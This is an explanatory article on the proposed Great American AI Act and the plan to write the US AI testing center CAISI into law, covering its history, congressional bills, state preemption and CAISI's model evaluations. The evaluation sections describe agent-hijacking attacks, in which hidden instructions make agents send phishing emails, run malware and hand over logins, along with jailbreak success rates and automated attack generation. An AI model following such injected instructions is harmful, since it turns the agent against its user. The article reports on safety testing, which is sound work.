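# The Great American AI Act and the plan to write the US AI testing center, CAISI, into law

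## How the United States came to have an AI testing center without a law behind it, 2023 to 2025

The Great American AI Act is a proposed United States law that would, among many other things, establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced AI models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced the plan in January 2026 and published a draft for comment that June. The House Science Committee approved a separate bill on the center the same month, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte's plan had not become law by December 2026.

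The center has existed since 2023, first as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and since June 2025 as CAISI, but Congress has never passed a law creating it. Its name, duties and place in the government all come from decisions by two administrations with quite different views of its purpose.

### A testing office inside a standards agency

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that specializes in measurement. NIST maintains the country's reference standards for quantities such as mass and time, and works with companies on voluntary technical standards. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine an AI company or keep a model off the market.

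NIST was a plausible home for an office concerned with dangerous AI because much of the difficulty in judging an AI model lies in measurement. Officials who want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon need a test that distinguishes real help from textbook knowledge, and they need to know how far to trust the result. In 2023 there were few agreed methods for this. NIST had some relevant experience because it had already published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems. NIST's lack of enforcement power may also have helped, since companies have less to fear from showing an unreleased model to an agency that cannot penalize them.

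On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, a written instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities in Historic Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, the order gave Commerce and several of its agencies work on standards, evaluation and company reporting. Two days after the signing, the administration announced that Commerce would establish AISI, through NIST, to support that work.

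In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide environments where researchers could test models for new risks and address known harms. Commerce timed the announcement to coincide with an international AI safety summit in Britain, and said the institute would work with similar institutes in allied countries, starting with Britain's.

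Press accounts disagree about when the institute was founded. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates it to 2023, while FedScoop, in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, dates it to late 2024. The government's record supports 2023. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, dates the announcement to November 1, 2023, and NIST held a workshop for the new institute on November 17.

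AISI arguably began real operations in early 2024. In February, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, and made Elham Tabassi of NIST its chief technology officer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, describes the institute both as already established and as still to come, which may explain some of the confusion about when it started. Late 2024 is too late, because by that autumn, according to the department, AISI had signed agreements with two leading developers and begun testing major new models before their release.

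### From AISI to CAISI

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute had been meant to support that order, but the new administration did not close it. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Lutnick presented this as a break with the past. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But the duties he then listed were less of a break. CAISI would stay inside NIST and continue to write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluate models for abilities that might threaten national security. It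 would still coordinate with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies.

What changed was mostly at the edges of the testing work:

- The center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", for which the statement gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The 2023 mission had been wider. Akin Gump's summary of it included reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy, and neither appears among the 2025 duties. Nor does the authentication of AI-generated content.
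- Foreign AI became a subject in its own right. CAISI would assess the systems of US adversaries, how widely people were adopting them, and whether they contained backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control.
- The international role nearly reversed. AISI was to align its work with that of allied institutes. CAISI was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

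Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) treated the change as another sign that the administration put innovation first, but noted that the evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities would continue. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had supported the institute, called the change a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". The list of duties supports that description where it covers testing American models for security risks, but the description fits less well with the loss of the work on discrimination and privacy, or with the new attitude to foreign regulation.

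### What a center without a statute lacks

Lutnick could rename the institute and rewrite its duties in a press release, without a vote in Congress, because an earlier commerce secretary had set it up. A future secretary could also move it, merge it into another part of NIST or shut it down without a vote.

Codifying the center would mean establishing it by act of Congress. A statute can fix the center's name, list its duties, specify who appoints its head and require it to report to congressional committees. An administration that wanted to abolish the center would then have to persuade Congress to change the law. But if the statute described the center's mission only in general terms, a commerce secretary could still redirect its work considerably within those terms.

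Funding is a related problem, and Congress handles it in two stages. An authorization permits spending on some purpose, usually up to a stated sum. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one fiscal year at a time. Congress often does one without the other. It gave $10 million for setting up AISI in its spending legislation for fiscal year 2024, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*, even though no law had authorized the institute by name. The center can therefore operate without a statute, but it needs money from the spending bills every year. Writing the center into law would not entirely solve this, because Congress can authorize a sum and then appropriate less, or nothing.

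A statute may also include a sunset clause, which ends a provision on a set date unless Congress renews it, so a center written into law is not necessarily permanent.

After a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. The committee may hold a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The majority's leaders typically decide whether the House will take it up. If the House passes the bill, the Senate must agree to the same text, which can mean negotiating over differences, and the president must sign it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A bill that is unfinished when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

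### The codification bills of 2024

Members of both parties tried to write AISI into law within months of its creation. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the Senate attempt, introducing the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) with two colleagues on April 18, 2024. The bill would also have set up a program to test AI systems with the help of national laboratories and private companies. It drew on recommendations from the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts.

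It also had industry support. Before the markup, more than 45 organizations, including technology companies and safety advocates, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee asking for a permanent institute. They cited competition as much as safety, warning that without such a body the country "risks ceding leadership to other countries". The letter appears in the committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The committee approved the bill on July 31 over objections from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its senior Republican. MeriTalk described support for the bill as otherwise strongly bipartisan.

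Obernolte made his first attempt on September 9, 2024, when he introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, H.R. 9497, with Democrat Ted Lieu and the two senior members of the House Science Committee, Republican Frank Lucas and Democrat Zoe Lofgren. The committee approved it two days later by voice vote, a method that doesn't record how each member voted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

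The two bills had the same general aim but differed considerably in their details. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared them provision by provision in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the source for most of what follows.

| | H.R. 9497 (House) | S. 4178 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
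| Main task | Advance the science of measuring AI reliability, security and safety; develop voluntary practices and standards | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI |
| Staff appointments under the bill | Up to 15, until 2029 | 30, until 2035 |
| Money authorized | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 | No stated sum |
| Sunset | Center's provisions end six years after enactment | Hiring authority ends in 2035; testing program ends after seven years |
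| Enforcement power | None | None |
| Furthest step | Committee approval, September 11, 2024 | Senate calendar, December 18, 2024 |

Obernolte's bill had dropped "safety" from the center's name nine months before Lutnick did, though it kept safety in the mission. It would also have barred federal and state governments from regulating a company on the basis of information the company had given NIST. The Senate bill addressed the same worry about sharing information by protecting companies' confidential material from public disclosure. Both provisions make sense for a center that depends on companies to hand over information voluntarily.

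That dependence was one of the Future of Life Institute's main criticisms. The institute expected voluntary cooperation to limit what either body could achieve. It wanted a clearer power to run tests directly, since government testers might do work that companies were unlikely to do themselves. It also thought $10 million was too little and the staffing provisions were too tight. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, said the House provision would extend NIST's authority to hire experts outside the normal process, in a report that LegiStorm lists as *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). On that description, the limit of 15 would apply only to special appointments, and NIST could still have hired other people in the usual way, which weakens the institute's criticism of the staffing provisions.

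Neither bill lost a vote, but both ran out of time before the Congress ended on January 3, 2025. The House never took up H.R. 9497 after the September markup, and the Budget Office did not send its estimate until December 18. Cantwell formally reported the Senate bill that same day, more than four months after her committee had approved it, and it was placed on the calendar of bills awaiting action, according to The Lobby's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. Floor time was scarce for AI bills generally. In September, Obernolte had promised to "fight" for floor time for a different measure, on reporting AI security incidents, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). In the Senate, Cruz's opposition probably mattered too, because the quick way to pass a bill late in a session requires that no senator object.

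The House Bipartisan AI Task Force, which party leaders had set up in February 2024 with Obernolte and Lieu as co-chairs, published its report at almost the same time, on December 17. The report had 253 pages and made 89 recommendations to Congress, according to Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). MeriTalk traces Obernolte's later plan to write CAISI into law to those recommendations. But the co-chairs had already put the idea into a bill three months earlier, and the report came too late to help that bill because only about two weeks of the Congress remained.

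No statute prevented Lutnick from renaming the institute in June 2025. If the Senate bill had passed, the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" would have been in federal law, and removing it would have taken another act of Congress. Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill in February 2026, as Axios reported in *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The new version would establish CAISI instead.

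## The January 2026 announcement and the months before the draft

Obernolte announced his second attempt to write the center into law about a month before Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill. On January 14, 2026, he opened a House hearing by saying that "the forthcoming Great American AI Act" would formalize CAISI within the Department of Commerce to advance AI evaluation and standard setting. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026) reproduces the whole hearing, and nothing Obernolte said there suggested that the bill would do anything else.

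The panel was the House Science Committee's Subcommittee on Research and Technology, which Obernolte chairs. MeriTalk called him chair of the full committee, but the committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) shows that Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, holds that post.

The hearing was about the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who had written the plan with David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Obernolte praised the plan for assigning CAISI to develop standards and evaluate frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. He also praised CAISI's recent report on the security implications of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

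### Obernolte's case for a statute

Obernolte's first argument was that CAISI's evaluations help other regulators. He wants existing agencies to oversee AI in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, would oversee AI in medical devices. Those agencies know their industries but may not know how to test an AI model. He thinks CAISI can build "a regulatory toolbox" for all of them, so that each agency doesn't have to invent its own methods.

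He explained the idea more fully at an industry conference in February, covered in MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. He said a model might be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and "completely benign" in a video game, so the rules should depend on where people use it.

His second argument was for continuity. He told Kratsios that CAISI and its predecessor performed many of the same functions, and that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand new agency" for a long-term mission. This somewhat overstates the change, since the Trump administration had kept the existing office, though no statute required it to.

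The toolbox argument does not justify testing whether a model can help someone break into computer networks. Such a model may be dangerous before any hospital or airline has adopted it, when it doesn't clearly fall under any sector's regulator. Obernolte offered a separate justification in his opening statement, where he spoke of AI-enabled cyberattacks and competition with China, but he did not connect it to the toolbox.

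### Kratsios's answer

Obernolte then asked whether Congress needed to codify the center. MeriTalk reported that Kratsios agreed, but his answer was less definite. He called CAISI "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" and welcomed its conversion from a safety institute, but he never said that Congress should pass a law. He didn't object either, and he seems to have supported codification as long as the center did the work he thought it should do.

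Kratsios said CAISI should concentrate on standards, which he called "what NIST is really good at", because good standards would help the technology spread across many industries. Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, asked him about a bill that she and Obernolte were sponsoring to standardize the documents that describe how a model performed in tests, which she compared to nutrition labels. In reply, Kratsios went further and said there was "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models.

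Kratsios reasoned that most businesses will use smaller models, fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular job on data that the leading developers never had. He argued that the most useful thing NIST could do was develop the science of measuring models, so that a company in finance, health or agriculture could evaluate its own. When another Democrat, George Whitesides of California, asked about AI systems that improve themselves, Kratsios favored federal research on the problem but said that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good.

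Obernolte's and Kratsios's positions overlapped, because a toolbox for sector regulators is largely a set of measurement methods. But they differed over frontier models. Obernolte presented testing them as part of CAISI's essential work, while Kratsios thought the models already got too much attention. Yet by Obernolte's account, the plan Kratsios co-wrote gave CAISI the task of testing them.

### Why the choice between standards and testing matters

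A center that mainly writes measurement standards can do much of its work on models that anyone can buy or download. It needs statisticians, measurement scientists and people who can get companies to agree. It can spend a year or more on a document and then publish it. It needs no new legal powers because its standards are voluntary.

People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities ideally see a model before its release. They may need a version without the safeguards that make the public model refuse harmful requests, so they can find out what it is able to do. They need specialists in biology, chemistry and computer intrusion, some with security clearances, as well as secure facilities and a lot of computing power. They have to work to the developers' release schedules, and they can't publish everything because a full account of a successful test might serve as instructions for causing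 harm. The testing depends on developers handing over their models, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

Staffing is probably the hardest part. Kratsios acknowledged this at another House hearing in July 2026, covered in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector and that the center needed resources to recruit them for "tours of duty". He described testing and evaluation as important work and did not complain that it was overemphasized, so his view may have shifted since January.

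A center can both set standards and test models, and each job helps the other, because evaluators need sound methods and can only develop them by trying them on real models. But CAISI received just $10 million for fiscal year 2026, so it is hard to avoid putting one job ahead of the other. A statute that mentioned only standards would leave a commerce secretary free to end the testing.

Cuts at NIST complicated the plan, because codifying one center would do little to protect the laboratories and staff around it. Haley Stevens of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the administration's 2026 budget request would cut the agency's funding by $325 million and eliminate 500 jobs in its laboratory programs. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said that NIST had already fired more than 400 people. Kratsios replied that he was not familiar with those firings. McKenzie (2026)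 reported in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* that Congress was on course to reject most of the proposed budget cut.

### The dispute over state laws

Obernolte's first question to Kratsios had been about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption was then a separate subject from the CAISI bill, but by June the same text covered both.

Congress had already failed twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that in November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. A second attempt to block state laws, through the annual defense bill, failed in December.

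Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in full in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its main instructions were these:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money.
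- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- Sacks and Kratsios were to write a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws.

The recommendation could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or how state governments buy and use AI. The order did not place the same limit on the lawsuits.

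An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the administration still needed Congress. At the hearing, Obernolte described the order as an acknowledgment that the president could not settle the matter alone. Zoe Lofgren, the full committee's senior Democrat, called the order unconstitutional and objected to preempting the states while Congress passed nothing of its own. Kratsios promised to work with lawmakers over the coming weeks and months but avoided saying what the federal standard would cover, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

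By February Obernolte had linked CAISI to the question of what states may regulate. He told the conference that CAISI would supply the tools and sector agencies would do the regulating, but that "you have to pair that with" a framework defining for states which matters are reserved for the federal government. He said that with all of these in place, "you've got something that really hangs together".

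He described the failed moratorium as a "messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee, and said people had misunderstood it as an attempt to shut states out. This time he wanted preemption and federal rules to pass "in the same piece of legislation", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). That answered at least part of Lofgren's objection, but it meant a bill about one office would also need to contain rules for AI.

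### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, the administration released the recommendation that the December order had called for. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that earlier White House documents had mostly set out strategy, whereas in this one the administration asked Congress to legislate. Two of the recommendation's positions were directly relevant to Obernolte's plan.

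One was that states should not be allowed to regulate the development of AI because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted by PYMNTS. This distinguished building a model from using one, and the June draft would rely on a similar distinction.

The other concerned the federal government. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. Writing CAISI into law could fit within that limit, since the center already existed and made no binding rules. But if Democrats insisted on federal oversight of AI developers, the position left few obvious places to put it.

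Democrats complained that the framework left out labor, privacy, transparency, recourse for consumers and a serious role for states, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They also had reason to wait, because they expected more leverage if they won the House in November. Lieu, who had led the House task force with Obernolte and was now helping to write his party's AI framework, favored waiting.

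### How the plan became a bipartisan bill

Obernolte needed Democratic support because most bills take 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, more than Republicans had. He had said in February that any substantial AI law would therefore have to be bipartisan.

Some of the less contentious work went into a separate bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, which Obernolte and Lieu introduced on April 27. It combined more than 20 existing bipartisan proposals on subjects such as testing methods, research computing, education and AI-enabled fraud. The sponsors' summary, in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), does not mention preempting state laws.

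Obernolte negotiated the harder bargain with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. By mid-May the press was reporting that the talks were going well and that a deal might block some state laws, including ones in California and New York. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) cited those reports in a letter opposing preemption and warned that preemption could threaten Massachusetts laws such as the ban on deepfake revenge pornography.

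Trahan took part despite that opposition because she thought delay was worse. She told reporters that she did not want Congress to stand aside and let "a couple of powerful private companies" set the rules, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. When the draft came out, she stressed protection for workers and "real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

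Frontier models had also become harder to treat as a side issue after Anthropic told the administration in April about Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, Steidler (2026) considers this essential to understanding why the legislation was needed.

Industry had its own reasons to accept federal rules, since states kept passing laws and the December order had not delivered what many companies hoped for. By then OpenAI was urging Congress to build on existing state measures, and Semafor expected the draft to reflect standards from California, Illinois and New York. This suggested a possible trade: Republicans would get limits on state regulation, and Democrats would get national duties, modeled partly on state law, for the largest developers.

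Someone would have to administer those duties, and CAISI was probably the easiest choice because the White House opposed a new rulemaking body and CAISI already had technical staff and working relationships with the companies. Obernolte had promised to make CAISI permanent. The plan now also gave it considerably more to do and tied its future to preemption, a much more divisive question than whether the government should have a testing center.

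Obernolte and Trahan published the draft on June 4, two days after Trump signed an order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The draft is 269 pages long, and two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined in releasing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its first title is "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance" (Obernolte and Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

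The sponsors released the draft for comment before introducing a bill, which left little time before the November elections. Cantwell answered "It's June" when Semafor asked her that week whether Congress could pass an AI law in 2026.

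## What CAISI tests and how, 2025 to 2026

The DeepSeek report that Obernolte praised in January 2026 is a good example of the work a CAISI law would protect. CAISI released the report on September 30, 2025, and updated the announcement on November 20. Press coverage such as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) followed in early October, which may be why accounts of the report give different dates.

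### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some were public, while CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private so that developers could not train their models on the questions.

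DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, did worse than the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

The security tests covered two kinds of attack. One, agent hijacking, targets AI agents, which are models that can act through other software, for example by reading email and running programs. NIST explains in a research post that the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and a vulnerable agent follows them instead of doing what its user asked. CAISI ran the agents in a simulated environment, where the hijacked ones sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek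 model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents using American frontier models.

In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who words a harmful request to get around the model's training to refuse it. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

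These results are good evidence that a company choosing among the seven models in autumn 2025 would have taken a larger security risk with DeepSeek, but they are weaker evidence for broader claims. A ratio of 12 does not show how often the attacks worked, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The political test covered only one party's claims, so it cannot show how neutral the American models are in general.

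A model that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones. The center saw this when it tested the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted the old hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but NIST reported that the success rate rose sharply once testers designed attacks specifically for it.

### The evaluations that followed

CAISI published at least four more evaluations of Chinese models between December 2025 and July 2026. All four models were open-weight or about to be, meaning anyone could download them and run them on their own computers.

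| Model and developer | Published | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 12, 2025 | Eight ability benchmarks; censorship in four languages | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | May 1, 2026 | Nine ability benchmarks in five fields; cost on seven | About eight months behind the American frontier |
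| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Nine ability benchmarks; hijacking and misuse tests | About level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 23, 2026 | One benchmark on exploiting software flaws; one simulated network | Well below the best American models at hacking, but above GLM-5.2 |

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one figure so that it can say, for example, that one model is eight months behind another. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties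 that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

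DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI reached a different result partly because it used tasks that developers had not seen. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a widely used public set of software problems, the scores were 74% and 81%. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that DeepSeek tuned its model to public benchmarks, though PortBench may just be a harder test that separates strong models from weaker ones. The eight-month figure also doesn't apply equally to all subjects, since V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics.

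NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the security tests in more detail. An AI agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and the testers hide malicious instructions in them. For each model, malicious task and hiding place, they picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that keeps devising new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

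In CAISI's misuse tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it did not refuse any of ten other tasks, which involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. For the biology questions, CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone.

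The misuse comparison may not have been like for like. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' added filters, because the public gets them that way. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who had downloaded it would use it. This is a reasonable choice, but part of the American advantage may come from the filters. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own online service might give different results. It also pointed out that people can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model they run themselves, so resistance to jailbreaks offers limited protection in that case.

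CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3 together. They concentrated on hacking because the model was new and the way Moonshot hosted it restricted what they could run. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest models.

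NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker, so the test can't show how the model would do against a well-run company. Scores on the benchmark for exploiting software flaws are also somewhat uncertain, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this assessment and 21% in CAISI's report earlier that month.

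### Do the comparisons with China serve politics?

All five of these evaluations were of Chinese models. When Lutnick announced the first results, in 2025, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American industry, so it has an obvious interest in such findings.

CAISI's methods are its best defense. For the V4 Pro evaluation, it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Several of its findings also did not suit Lutnick's message. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the 2025 finding on cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the model was highly censored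 in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The measurements therefore look fairly trustworthy. Political influence is easier to see in what CAISI chooses to publish. It has released a detailed account of how GLM-5.2 handles malicious requests, but for American models it mostly publishes only the scores it includes for comparison. Those scores can still be informative. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on the benchmark for exploiting software flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5.

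### How CAISI gets access to unreleased models

CAISI tests American models, often before their public release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

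The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterward and joint research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of this kind, some on advanced models still unreleased.

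The testing can also help developers find flaws in their systems. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's work with NIST uncovered two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but researchers then found a way to combine them with a known hijacking technique. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that OpenAI's agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

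CAISI cannot legally compel a company to provide a model for testing before release. If a company declines, CAISI can test the public version after release like any other customer, or download the model if it is open-weight. But it would then learn of a dangerous ability only after the public had access to it, and with a closed model, the developer's filters might hide the ability from the testers.

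Critics see this dependence on goodwill as the main weakness. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described an industry that the government has largely left to police itself. Defenders can point to the 40 evaluations and to fixes like OpenAI's. Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that the science of evaluation depends on sustained collaboration and that one-off testing isn't enough. The record shows that voluntary access can work when both sides benefit. It provides less evidence about what would happen if CAISI's findings threatened to delay a profitable release, when a company would have the most reason to stop cooperating.

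### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump's June order set up a different route for reviewing models before release. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires nothing of developers. It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
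2. If the model does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. A May draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or permit for new models.

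The order doesn't mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The May draft left Commerce out of the consultation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still thought the government might build on CAISI's evaluations, because CAISI has so much of the government's technical expertise.

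Secrecy may be one reason for the omission, since CAISI's official mission is to lead *unclassified* evaluations and the order calls for a classified process. The order deals only with hacking, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks. So a law that made CAISI permanent would not by itself make this review permanent.

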